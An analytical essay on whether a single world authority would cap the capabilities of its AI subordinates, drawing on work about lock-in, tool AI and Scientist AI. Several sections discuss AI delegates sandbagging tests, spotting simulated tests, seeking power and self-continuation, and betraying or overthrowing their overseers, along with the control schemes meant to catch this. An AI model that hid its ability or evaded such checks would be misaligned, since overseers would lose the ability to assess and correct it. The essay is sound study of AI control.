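# Which tasks need highly capable AI subordinates, and whether a single ruling authority would keep limits on them

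## What a capability cap on AI subordinates is, and why a ruler would set one

A capability cap is a limit on how capable an AI system may be. A government that rules through AI systems could set one to keep them weaker than itself, so that none could outmanoeuvre it and take its place. For example, a world authority might use several million AI systems to collect taxes, balance power grids, inspect laboratories, write software and guard computer networks, while keeping each one less capable than whoever runs the authority. More capable systems would do some of this work better, and a few jobs may be beyond the capped ones altogether. Writers on AI disagree about which jobs those are, and about whether an authority with no enemies abroad would keep the cap despite these drawbacks.

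### The singleton and its delegates

Such a world is usually called a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines the term as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and must have effective control over the main features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The threats include internal ones, so a world government that its own security systems could depose would not qualify, even if it faced no external threats.

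Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, and even a moral code that enforces itself so well that the world acts as one. Any of these can contain a great variety of agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, so it helps to have separate terms for the parts. The central authority is whoever holds final power, whether an AI system, a group of humans or a mixture. A delegate is an AI system that carries out work for the central authority. A faction is a group within the central authority that has its own aims and some delegates of its own.

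Competing states would probably not keep a cap on their AI subordinates for long. Bostrom observes that other states may overtake a stagnating state, invade it or draw off its people, and that none of these corrections operates inside a singleton, a world with a single ruling authority. A country that limited its own AI workforce would face the same dangers, and fear of them would push it to raise the cap. In a singleton, any pressure to raise the cap would have to come from within, through emergencies, the continuing drawbacks of using weaker systems, or factions.

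### Why a ruler would want weak subordinates

An ordinary employer worries that a manager will shirk or steal. A ruler has the worse worry that a subordinate will try to take his place, which the political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes as the peculiar feature of relations between dictators and their right-hand men. Students of autocracy speak of a loyalty-competence trade-off, in which the qualities that make a subordinate useful also make him more dangerous. In *Dictators and their Viziers*, Egorov and Sonin (2011) used this trade-off to explain why insecure rulers tend to hire mediocre but loyal ministers.

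AI delegates would be in a stronger position than any minister because they would do nearly all the work. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a study of how AI could make institutions last, divides past coups and revolutions into those that a regime's essential supporters launched or allowed and those that succeeded despite them. If an authority automates its army and police, its delegates become its essential supporters. The first kind of overthrow is the more common. Reliably loyal delegates would prevent it, but it is the kind to worry about if nobody can be sure of their loyalty.

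It is also easier for an authority to check a delegate that is no more capable than its testers. Suppose the authority puts a delegate in a simulated crisis and watches what it does. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that testers at least as competent as the delegate will know of any flaw in the simulation that could reveal it is a test, and will recognise a harmful move. They can't rely on doing either if the delegate is well above their level.

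A cap on each delegate protects the authority against a single system that could outwit it, but does not limit what a million delegates could do together. For example, an army of ordinary soldiers can depose a brilliant general. The authority therefore needs another safeguard against many systems that act together.

### Ability and permission

Limiting what a system can do differs from limiting what it is allowed to do, though people often confuse the two. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme for the oil company ExxonMobil that grades an AI agent's technical ability on one five-step scale and its permitted autonomy on another. Ability sets an upper bound on autonomy, and the organisation may choose any level below it. A system able to run a whole plant might only be allowed to give advice. Firms often treat people the same way, as when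 an engineer who could do a job alone still needs a signature first. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) makes the same distinction from the designer's side. It takes one agent and one request for an economic report, and varies only how involved the user stays.

The word "capabilities" is sometimes used to mean permissions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends "least privilege", under which an agent's "capabilities" shrink to the minimum that its current task requires, but its practical advice concerns file access, network access and fresh authorisation for anything out of scope. A capability cap would instead mean never building the more capable agent, or never putting it to work.

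A capability cap still limits an AI delegate that gets around its permissions. If a highly capable delegate is allowed only to advise but talks an official into handing over passwords, it can use its full ability to act on its own. A capped delegate could do less with the same passwords, but the ruler would also lose the good advice that a more capable one could give. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) favours separating reasoning from execution as a way to retain useful performance, but notes that the restriction works only if somebody enforces it and if the reviewers can assess the actions proposed to them. Restricting permissions therefore sacrifices less useful performance than a cap, but it is the weaker limit on a much more capable subordinate, whose proposals reviewers may not be able to follow.

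An older term for capping an AI system's ability is "stunting", which means restricting its intellectual faculties or the information that reaches it. EA Forum's *Capability control method* lists stunting with confinement ("boxing"), incentives and tripwires, and contrasts all four with methods that shape an AI system's goals. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group page on Bostrom's book about superintelligence, objects that boxing, stunting and tripwires seem only to stall a superintelligence. That is a fair objection from someone who hopes to use one, but an authority that decides what anyone may build could be content to stall it permanently.

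The obvious way for a ruler to enforce a cap is to test each AI subordinate and reject any that score too high. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) gives a reason to distrust this method. In its model, the designer knows neither an AI system's preferences nor its abilities, and the system can hide ability but cannot fake it. A high score therefore proves that the system is capable, but a low score proves very little, since a capable system may have failed on purpose, known as sandbagging.

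Bergemann and his co-authors then let the designer test the systems before choosing which actions to permit. If more capable systems are also better aligned with her, she does as well by testing as she would with complete knowledge. Testing doesn't help if more capable systems are more biased against her wishes, and she can then do no better than offer every system the same set of permitted actions. A ruler who believes in the loyalty-competence trade-off believes she is in the second situation.

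Such a ruler would do better to limit a delegate's computing resources than to examine its output. *Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, a forum post, suggests slower processors, less memory or a smaller neural network, but also gives the counterargument that nobody knows how much computing power is enough, or where "above human level" ends and danger begins. Because of this uncertainty, a cautious authority would have to set the cap lower than might be necessary, and so give up more useful capability.

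### Absolute and relative caps

An absolute cap limits subordinates to a fixed level of ability, while a relative cap keeps them a set distance below the central authority. If the authority's ability is 100 on some scale, an absolute cap of 60 and a relative cap of 40 points below the authority both limit subordinates to 60. But if the authority is an AI system and improves itself to 150, the absolute cap stays at 60 while the relative cap rises to 110. Every subordinate is then allowed to be more capable than the authority originally was.

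Under a relative cap, the delegates are meant to become more capable as the centre does, so growth in their ability doesn't show that the limit has failed. But a relative cap preserves only the gap between the delegates and the centre. Other safeguards that have not improved, such as a human inspector or an old lock, face more capable systems than before. Under an absolute cap, these safeguards keep their advantage, but the delegates fall further behind the frontier, the highest level of AI capability at the time. The two kinds of cap hardly differ if the centre consists of humans whose abilities do not improve, because a limit set relative to them then stays about the same.

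OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) proposes a moving ceiling. It calls for "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, to be loosened as safety methods improve and human capabilities grow. The ceiling may be above human intelligence, since the proposal leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed that level. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

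A singleton could check compliance and impose penalties itself, but it would still need a way to measure capability. OpenAI prefers perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Kaplan (2026), replying for OpenAI's rival Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, said that this score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn, among other things, to solve science problems and write code. A delegate held to a fixed perplexity could keep improving at the work that makes it both useful and dangerous.

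### When an authority would lift the cap

How much a ruler loses by capping its subordinates depends on the work. A frontier-demanding task is one that delegates well below the frontier cannot do acceptably, even in large numbers or with more time. Designing a better AI system may be such a task. Checking tax returns probably is not, since more checkers can get through more returns. An AI system at the centre could do frontier-demanding tasks itself, though they would take up its attention, whereas a human centre would not have that option.

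A simple rule ties these pieces together. Let *g* be the gain from using abler delegates, *r* the added chance that they betray the authority, and *L* what the authority would lose if they did. It lifts the cap when

*g* > *r* × *L*.

The chance *r* applies to the whole workforce rather than to each delegate, since a million copies of one system might well turn against the ruler together. It includes only the risk that uncapped delegates add, because capped delegates are not perfectly safe either.

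The numbers in this example are invented to illustrate the rule and are not estimates. If more capable delegates would bring a gain of 0.5 but add a 1% risk of a loss of 100, the expected loss is 0.01 × 100 = 1. That is twice the gain, so the authority refuses them. If an emergency raises the gain to 5 while the risk and the loss stay the same, the gain exceeds the expected loss and the authority accepts them.

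An authority that prizes its own survival above everything would set *L* so high that ordinary gains would not justify using abler delegates. But if an emergency threatened to bring the authority down, and abler delegates would cut the chance of that by *p*, the gain would be *p* × *L*. *L* would then appear on both sides, and the rule would reduce to *p* > *r*, however much the authority valued survival. With a loss of 100, for example, a gain of 5 is a five-point cut in the chance of ruin, which outweighs a one-point rise in the chance of betrayal.

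A faction can gain by lifting the cap even in normal times, because others bear most of the possible loss. For example, a ministry might keep the whole gain of 0.5 from abler delegates but bear only a tenth of the loss if they turned on the authority. Its expected loss is 0.1, so it lifts the cap and expects to come out 0.4 ahead, while everyone else faces an expected loss of 0.9. On these figures, the ministry would still benefit from lifting the cap if it kept anything more than a fifth of the gain.

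When abler delegates would bring a recurring gain, say 0.5 a year, whether to keep the cap depends on how often the authority runs the risk of betrayal. If the 1% risk also recurs every year, the expected annual loss is 1, twice the gain, so even a patient authority has no reason to lift the cap. Over a century, the chance of at least one betrayal would reach about 63%. But if the authority runs the risk only once, because a new design is either loyal or it isn't, the expected loss stays at 1 while the gain accumulates. The gain equals the loss after two years and is ten times as large after twenty. An authority that thinks this way will sooner or later want to lift the cap, even without a crisis. Which case applies depends partly on whether delegates' goals drift as they learn, a possibility that *AGI and Lock-in* takes seriously and does not claim to rule out.

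The risk *r* could also fall from 1%. With a gain of 0.5 and a loss of 100, the ruler breaks even at a risk of 0.5%, so better methods of making delegates loyal could lower the risk enough to end the cap. But the ruler has to act on an estimate of *r*, and a delegate that can hide its ability can distort that estimate.

There are four competing views of what an authority would do. One is that an authority without rivals can keep its delegates limited more or less indefinitely, because it can tolerate slow and wasteful safeguards that a competitor could not. Supporters of tool AI, meaning systems that produce information or plans and leave the acting to others, think that tools and narrow services can do the demanding work, so nobody needs highly capable subordinates with broad discretion. Their critics reply that agent AI, which chooses and carries out actions itself, will outperform and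 displace tools, and that the limits will fail as this happens. Others would keep the cap almost everywhere but exempt a few functions. *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic similarly waits 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, but exempts alignment, security and safety work. It criticizes the company for deciding the exemptions itself.

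## The view that an authority without rivals can keep its subordinates limited

A cap on the capabilities of AI subordinates is easier to keep without foreign rivals. Supporters of a lasting cap have to show that limited subordinates can keep the authority in power and that nobody could penalize it for using them. They don't have to show that limited subordinates work as well as more capable ones.

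### What a world authority can forbid

Bostrom lists several problems that a singleton could solve but independent powers may not be able to. One is the arms race, which is expensive even if no war follows. A single authority can end arms races, including a race to build more capable AI systems.

Bostrom also sees no firm reason to expect evolutionary pressures to push in good directions, and suggests that a singleton could reshape the "fitness function", the rule that determines which traits help their bearers survive and multiply. He argues this at greater length in *The Future of Human Evolution*, which describes a scenario where unregulated competition keeps producing complex and intelligent beings but eliminates the kinds that people care about. For AI delegates, the fitness function is whatever decides which designs get copied. Buyers in a free market copy the design that does the most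 work for the money. An authority could instead copy only designs that stay under its capability cap, so any design above the cap would have no successors.

A world government could ban a practice that helps its users win contests but has results the government's leaders dislike, and using highly capable AI subordinates might be such a practice. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, gives an example of what happens when nobody can impose such a ban. Farming fed more people from the same land than foraging did, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, and foragers had to migrate, die or take up farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, and Assadi doubts that most people would have chosen the change.

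Competitors sometimes keep restrictions that put them at a disadvantage. Assadi notes that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although it is generally safer and would probably make them more competitive. But he warns that this freedom may be temporary, because it depends on people living far above subsistence and on technology changing too fast for competition to weed out every disadvantageous practice. A world authority could keep such restrictions even if those conditions ended, because it could remove the competitors.

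Bostrom claims only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies let it prevent internal challenges. He does not explain how the authority would keep the security systems loyal.

### How limited systems could run a lasting institution

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman try to fill that gap in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that an AI-run institution with uncontested military and economic dominance could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. Their argument requires only AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Humans already produce energy and goods on a large scale, and China's government administers close to a fifth of the world's population. Many human regimes are fairly stable, even though their staff have goals of their own. AI delegates of similar ability would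 not age, and the institution could copy them freely. They add that AI well below human level in some areas might be enough.

If this is right, an authority could set an absolute cap on its subordinates' abilities at about human level and still do everything its survival requires. It would give up a great deal of other work that more capable subordinates could do.

If an institution has rivals, its safe AI systems have to work about as well as unsafe ones, or a rival using unsafe ones will pull ahead. A dominant institution can stop anyone from using unsafe systems, so its own safe systems can be slow and expensive. It could spend years studying how one AI delegate reasons, have several delegates do the same job and take a majority vote, or reset a delegate to an earlier, tested state after each task.

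*AGI and Lock-in* estimates the cost of a much more extreme safeguard, an AI watcher for every person on Earth. In 2022, $10 an hour rented eight Nvidia A100 chips, which together probably had at least the computing power of a human brain. At that price, watching 8 billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output, and there were only enough chips for a few million watchers. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, it would fall a thousandfold in 12 to 39 years, which would cut the annual cost to $0.7 trillion, less than 1% of world output in 2022. Chips are approaching physical limits, so the rates may not last, but the paper also predicts that AI will make society much richer. It suggests that far less surveillance would be enough.

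Wealth also makes it easier to choose stability over faster growth. An authority that wants all its citizens to live in comfort may achieve this with delegates of limited capability, after which faster growth adds little, but one that wants as much of something as possible never reaches that point. The paper argues that such an authority, if it cares as much about the distant future as about the present, would mainly want to ensure that most of the resources in space are used well, and that long-term stability is essential for this. That is a good reason to keep its goals fixed but a weaker one to keep its delegates limited, since more capable delegates might reach those resources sooner or use them better.

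If all else fails, the institution can halt technical progress. It would then never have to test an AI system more capable than its testers, or apply its old goals to situations nobody had foreseen. *AGI and Lock-in* claims with particular confidence that a civilisation could last millions of years on Earth, because it could do so while stagnating completely. The paper also briefly considers an institution that relies on less effective AI because that AI's goals are more stable. This is very close to a cap on capability, and the paper says such an institution might have to monitor people closely enough to stop them from developing more effective AI.

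Similarly, according to the paper, Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, then rearmed after an American fleet arrived in 1853, presumably out of fear. The case fits the theory well, since the limit lasted without foreign rivals and fell when one appeared. But this limit was fairly easy to keep, because a country at peace loses little by having few guns, whereas a cap on AI delegates would affect nearly all the work the authority needs done.

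### Research by systems that need approval

Research is harder to reconcile with this view, because an AI doing research has to learn things that nobody has tested it on, and what it learns might change its goals. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes a way to use such a system without trusting it much.

The institution begins with an AI system it trusts. For each fact or skill that the field requires, the institution experiments to find the smallest change that gives the system that knowledge, then tests the changed system thoroughly. The system can then spend a long time researching its topic. Copies of the system that spend much less time on the topic supervise it and must approve every insight or new design.

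Suppose an AI researcher spends the equivalent of two years looking for a better battery material. Copies of it that have spent one day on the subject then read the proposal. They might ask whether the material is explosive, whether the factory could also make weapons, and why the design needs a particular rare chemical. If the answers satisfy them, the institution can keep the design and reset the researcher to its earlier state, which erases any change in its goals over those two years.

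The supervisors are useful because they have not had the same two years of experience as the researcher. They know less but are just as intelligent, and whatever changed the researcher's goals has probably not changed theirs. The scheme therefore works under a cap on capability, since it doesn't require any participant to be more capable than the others.

But a day may not be long enough to understand two years' work. *AGI and Lock-in* acknowledges that supervisors with less context may misjudge the value of a delegate's work, but suggests they might still be able to stop anything catastrophic. That may be good enough in battery research, because a failed battery only wastes money. In AI research, a small change to a training method could look harmless and still alter the goals of every delegate trained afterwards. Supervisors could refuse whatever they did not fully understand, but the authority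 would then lose the discoveries that are hardest to explain. The paper sketches the scheme and reports no trial of it.

The paper also suggests a way to build stronger AI. Each new system would be only slightly more capable than any one of its testers, and several testers with more processing power would check each of its decisions. The hope is that many fast systems together can outdo a slower one that is a little more intelligent. An authority could use this method to raise its cap in small steps, but it would have to judge the testers correctly each time.

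### From ten years in power to a thousand

An authority does not need all these safeguards from the start. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, restates the argument of *AGI and Lock-in* and adds an explanation of how a temporary hold on power could become permanent. A world government that is very likely to survive for ten years could use that time to secure its survival for the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure another forty. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He also argues that any worldwide institution, dictatorial or not, could last longer because it faces no outside competition.

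Whether this works depends on how quickly the danger falls. Suppose, for illustration, that the government has a 10% chance of losing power in its first ten years, and that each later period is twice as long as the one before. If that chance halves with each period, to 5%, 2.5% and so on, the government has about an 81% chance of lasting indefinitely. If it stays at 10% per period, the annual risk still falls by about half each period, but the government has only a 48% chance of surviving the first seven periods, or 1,270 years, and will eventually lose power.

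The cap could also end while the authority survives. Both works are mainly about how an institution could preserve its goals. A cap is only a means to those goals, and the authority might drop it once it trusted its delegates.

To prevent this, the founders could write the cap into a constitution. Forethought describes how a dominant power could train an AI system to enforce such a constitution, store copies of the system in many places, and reload the original to check that later systems still obey it. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The cap could then last as long as the enforcement system did. But the founders would have to give up their power to change it, and *AGI and Lock-in* accepts that almost nobody might be willing to do that.

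### What the authority cannot afford to neglect

The argument in *AGI and Lock-in* depends on reliably loyal delegates, but a ruler who already had them would have little reason for a cap. The paper predicts that people will be able to make human-level systems loyal enough, given sufficient time and investment. It argues that this is easier because the systems need not be far above human level, need not compete with unsafe ones, and need only have values close to those of the institution. A cap helps with the first condition by keeping delegates at a level where loyalty is easier to establish, but it does not establish loyalty by itself.

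Limited delegates may also have to watch systems that are not limited. The paper concedes that a loyal AI system could struggle to supervise a disloyal one that was much better at some tasks. It concludes that the institution might have to stay at the cutting edge of AI, "possibly by prohibiting all superior forms of AI". Such a ban would let the institution keep its delegates limited, because a delegate of fixed ability is already at the frontier if nobody else has anything better.

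The ban therefore has to cover everyone, including the authority's own laboratories. Suppose the authority caps its security delegates at 60 on some scale of ability, and a hidden group builds a system that scores 80. The authority might still win by having more delegates, but they might not recognise an attack. It could let a few delegates reach 80, but it would then have to trust systems that the rest could not check. The security of the cap therefore depends on how well the authority knows what everyone else is building.

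Finnveden and his co-authors name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need. They worry that some hacks could cause worldwide damage in a highly centralised world but not in a more divided one. Redundancy is a good defence against ordinary accidents. If three computers each have an independent 1% chance of error, a majority vote goes wrong only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three share a flaw, an attacker who finds it can corrupt them all, and the vote offers no protection. An authority that runs millions of copies of one trusted delegate has this problem. It could use several different designs, but would then have to establish the loyalty of each.

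Stagnation is also risky over very long periods. The paper cites an estimate that natural disasters pose about a 1 in 10,000 risk of existential catastrophe per century. At that rate, a civilisation as fragile as the present one would have only a 37% chance of surviving for a million years. An AI civilisation should do much better, because it could store energy or use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked the sun, but it would need these technologies before it stagnated. In one or two billion years the changing sun will kill all complex life on Earth, and an institution that wanted to outlast the planet would need significant further technical progress to reach other solar systems.

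This is hardly an urgent reason to lift a cap, because an authority could make the necessary progress first and stop afterwards, or keep its delegates at human level and let them take a hundred thousand years over the spacecraft. But the need for that progress does mean that the safest form of the argument, in which nothing ever changes, works only on Earth. The paper makes a less confident claim about longer periods, that a society could more likely than not remain stable for a trillion years if it met no alien civilisation.

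Finnveden and his co-authors mostly claim that such an institution is feasible, and say little about how likely anyone is to build one. MacAskill goes further. Forethought considers a single dominant power reasonably likely in the decades after human-level AI, and expects its leaders to try to entrench themselves, as rulers often have. This is evidence that rulers would want to stay in power, but much weaker evidence that they would keep their delegates weak to do so.

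### Whether an order without competitors decays

The economist Robin Hanson suspects that a lack of rivals could be dangerous. In *Will World Government Rot?* he observes that some systems improve with age while others decay, and asks which a world government would do. Large software systems become harder to change as programmers add features, because parts that used to be separate come to depend on each other. Reorganising the code helps for a time, but owners almost always replace it eventually. Legal systems also become more tangled, older firms grow more slowly, and empires rise and fall. Industries dominated by very few firms innovate much less than those with many.

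Hanson also uses nuclear power as an example, but draws nearly the opposite lesson to Assadi. Assadi takes the restrictions on it as a sign that societies can keep to a choice even when it means giving up benefits. Hanson argues that strong regulation raised the industry's costs and greatly reduced what it could achieve. Both could be right, because a cap might last for a very long time while slowly damaging the authority that maintains it.

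If the authority decayed into competing states, each would have a reason to build more capable AI than its neighbours, which would threaten the cap. Assadi notes that no state has ever ruled the whole world, and that one could last a million years before breaking up and still leave most of the future to competition. But a cap that held for a million years would be a great success.

The methods in *AGI and Lock-in* address part of Hanson's worry. An authority can restore a delegate from a clean copy, which nobody can do with an ageing official. It can also remove one cause of software decay by stopping the changes that programmers must keep adapting to. But restoring the delegates does not simplify the laws, supply chains and computer networks they work with, which could keep getting more complicated as long as anything in the world kept changing.

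Bostrom argues that a singleton need not be rigid and unimaginative like a large human bureaucracy. A good singleton might deliberately maintain varied societies within itself, so that some could succeed where others failed. Assadi likewise distinguishes competition that someone sets up for a purpose from competition that nobody controls. In motor racing, teams compete fiercely while the organisers limit the size of everyone's engine. An authority could similarly let its laboratories compete to get the most out of delegates at a fixed level of ability, provided it caught any that cheated.

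A further objection is that competition continues inside a singleton. Hanson expects large political systems to turn to internal conflicts once the outside threat weakens. AI designs that spend less time checking whether their successors are loyal could also spread faster than more careful ones. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that such differences decide who wins only when the competitors start out roughly equal. If one coalition already dominates and can produce as many loyal agents as it likes, a new technology is unlikely to help a weak group overtake it. The coalition can also check every successor, since even a very thorough check would use far fewer resources than a rebellion would destroy. This reply is strong when the challenger is a small group of outsiders, but much weaker if the dominant coalition splits into factions of similar strength, because those factions would be roughly equal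 competitors.

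## The view that tools and narrow services are enough

A ruler loses little by limiting how capable its AI subordinates are if hardly any of its work needs a highly capable agent. Supporters of tool AI roughly agree that such agents are rarely needed, but they disagree about what to use instead. Some want many narrow systems, and others want a very intelligent system that only answers questions. The second option would not satisfy a ruler who insists that every subordinate be weak.

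Suppose a world health ministry wants a drug for a strain of tuberculosis that resists existing treatments. Somebody has to choose which compounds to try, run the experiments, interpret the results and decide what to do next. Each proposal divides this work differently between AI systems and whoever supervises them.

### Karnofsky's tool

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew the distinction between tools and agents in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of superintelligence. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions. Both kinds of system first use a data set *D* to calculate which action *A* would maximise some quantity *P*. An agent then carries out *A*, while a tool explains *A* to its user, along with the intermediate outcomes *A* would probably cause and other actions that would also lead to a high *P*.

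*Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces Karnofsky's example of a tool, Google Maps. It plans routes far better than he can, but he says it has no "utility" that it seeks to maximise. He also distinguished a tool from an agent locked in a box. Confinement frustrates the agent's aims, whereas a route planner doesn't need to be confined.

In the tuberculosis programme, a tool might rank 10,000 compounds by their chance of killing the bacterium and list the likely side effects of each. Humans make every decision. A chemist picks twenty compounds, a laboratory tests them, and someone enters the results into the tool and runs it again.

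This protects the ministry only if the chemist understands the options. *Tools versus agents* gives the example of an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and offers two plans, one to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases and make people young and immortal. Anyone would reject the first. But a proposed drug might rest on millions of calculations, and the chemist would see only the tool's short summary, in which a harmful proposal could look much like a good one.

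### Drexler's services

Karnofsky's tool could be a single system that advises on everything. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, instead divides the work among many systems. He treats advanced AI as a product of research and development that provides services, and objects to picturing it as a mind that pursues its own goals. A translation service, for example, has a defined job and a limited budget of time and computing power, and stops when the translation is done. Drexler thinks enough of these services could eventually automate everything a general agent could do.

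If Drexler is right, even the work of improving AI doesn't require a highly capable agent. One service might propose a new network design while others write the training code, assemble the data and look for security holes in the result. Better services make the next round of development faster, so capabilities could still grow very quickly. But no system has to rewrite itself, and people can inspect the results of each round before they start another.

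The health ministry would use one service to search the literature, another to suggest compounds, a third to run the laboratory robots and a fourth to criticise the statistics. Ai2, an American research institute, already divides research between systems in a similar way. Its CodeScientist system takes a research question, writes experiments as computer code, runs them and reports possible discoveries, while a separate system develops theories. Someone still has to pose the question, set the budget and decide what to do when the services disagree. Drexler leaves those choices to people, but an AI system at the centre of a singleton could make them too.

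A ruler who adopted this model would limit how many things each delegate can do rather than how well it does them. A service that designs molecules might be far better at that task than the central authority and still be no more of a threat than a chess program.

The work of narrow services is hard to integrate. The service that designs molecules may choose one that is impossible to manufacture cheaply, and the manufacturing service may fix this with a change that makes the drug toxic. A single system that understood chemistry, factories and patients could weigh all three at once. A defender of services can reply that a coordinating service could do the same, and that it would need broad knowledge but no authority to act on it and no task beyond the current plan. This is a good reply to the worry about unlimited goals, but it doesn't help a ruler who wants weak subordinates, because the coordinator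 would have to be a capable general planner.

AI has also become less narrow. Four years after the report, Drexler concluded that his abstract model still fitted AI development quite well, although language models looked nothing like what he had expected. One language model can now translate, write code and criticise statistics. It keeps these broad abilities even if the ruler gives it only narrow tasks, so the ruler has to rely on permissions to contain it if it misbehaves.

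### Aguirre and Tegmark's limits on combinations

Anthony Aguirre and Max Tegmark, physicists who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, want governments to pass laws that favour tools. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre says the danger comes from systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. He would allow powerful systems that lack at least one of these, with stricter rules for those closer to having all three. He would also cap computing power at 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train a system and 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second to run it. The second limit matters because a system that thinks much faster than its supervisors is hard to supervise even if it is no more intelligent than they are.

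Tegmark describes tool AI as controllable AI that helps people achieve particular goals. He thinks it could deliver nearly all the benefits people hope for from AI. One example is AlphaFold, which is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins, a very important task in biology, but can't do anything else.

The health ministry could use AlphaFold to study the bacterium's proteins, a general language model to read the literature, and an autonomous robot to run a fixed set of tests. Each lacks at least one of Aguirre's three properties: intelligence, generality and autonomy. A scientist would carry results from one to another and choose the next experiment. If the ministry replaced the scientist with a program to save time, it would have built a system with all three properties from permitted parts. The authority would therefore have to inspect whole systems as well as the models inside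 them.

### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, an intelligent system without goals, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They intend it to help human researchers and to guard against dangerous agents.

In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio blames unwanted goals on how companies train their models. The models first learn to imitate text written by people pursuing their own goals. Reinforcement learning then rewards them for getting results or pleasing the people who rate them. Staying in operation and gaining control help with almost any goal, so a model may come to seek them even though nobody asked it to.

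Scientist AI is meant to avoid both sources. Its main part, the Predictor, takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. For example, the Predictor might assign 0.05 to rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030, according to *The Case for Scientist AI* from LawZero, the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the system. Before training, a step called contextualisation separates facts, such as verified measurements, from things people have said. If a drug company writes that its compound is harmless, the data records only that the company wrote this, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true. The Predictor therefore learns to explain what people write rather than imitate it.

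The second safeguard is meant to remove any incentive for the Predictor to make its own predictions come true. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that his team will lose and then plays badly. The developers therefore score the Predictor only against a fixed set of data, never on what happens after it answers. It can still forecast the effects of its answers if someone asks.

A further component, the Explainer, suggests intermediate statements that might bear on a question. Suppose the ministry asks whether a compound will cure tuberculosis, and the Explainer suggests asking whether it can get through the bacterium's cell wall. The Predictor gives that a 40% chance. It puts the chance of a cure at 50% if the compound gets through and 5% if it doesn't. The overall chance should then be

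0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.23.

If the Predictor's direct answer is 60%, its answers are inconsistent, and training penalises this. Ordinary language models are not reliably consistent in this way. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests frontier models for this consistency, notes that earlier researchers found language models breaking even simpler rules of probability.

In a research programme, the Explainer would propose hypotheses and the Predictor would estimate each experiment's likely result. The Scaffold, which is ordinary computer code, would use those estimates to choose an experiment, following rules that people had written and could audit. Staff or robots would run the experiment. The Scaffold could include the results in its next question, and the developers could add them to the data for a later version of the Predictor.

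Before releasing an answer, the Scaffold uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm with and without it. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure will produce a deadly toxin. If the probability of harm is 1% without an answer and 30% with one, answering multiplies the odds of harm by about 42, so the Scaffold would refuse. People have to decide what counts as harm and how large an increase is acceptable. In a singleton, the central authority would make those decisions, and it would presumably treat its own overthrow as one of the most serious harms.

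Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, try to show that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*.

If untrained Predictors are sorted into groups with similar training error, *R* is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that fraction. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million.

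The proof is short, and its conclusion depends almost entirely on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm requires many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 crucial turns of conversation for each of 100 users. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. They say that this is only an illustration and that the theorem does not assume independence. But a neural network's mistakes are often far from independent. A Predictor that wrongly classed one kind of manipulation as harmless could make all 10,000 mistakes for that one reason. Bengio and colleagues concede that nobody can directly compute *C* or *R* in practice, although a search that found many dangerous Predictors would show that *R* is not small.

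Scientist AI does not cap capability. LawZero divides agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act, and says it wants to limit the last two while pursuing the first. That would suit a ruler who fears ambitious subordinates, but would be less reassuring to one who fears theft, since a faction that obtained the Predictor could build an agent around it. Bengio and colleagues' guarantee does not cover deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on the Predictor. They also assume that silence is the safe choice, which it may not be when a power grid is failing.

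### What Bengio's group has built

By late 2026 LawZero had substantial funding but had not yet shown a working Scientist AI. It had about 40 staff in July (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*), and its immediate aim was to build a guardrail that could attach to other companies' models. That month the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) said it would use to train and evaluate core components at scale. Canada and Germany then provided 300 million Canadian dollars (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*).

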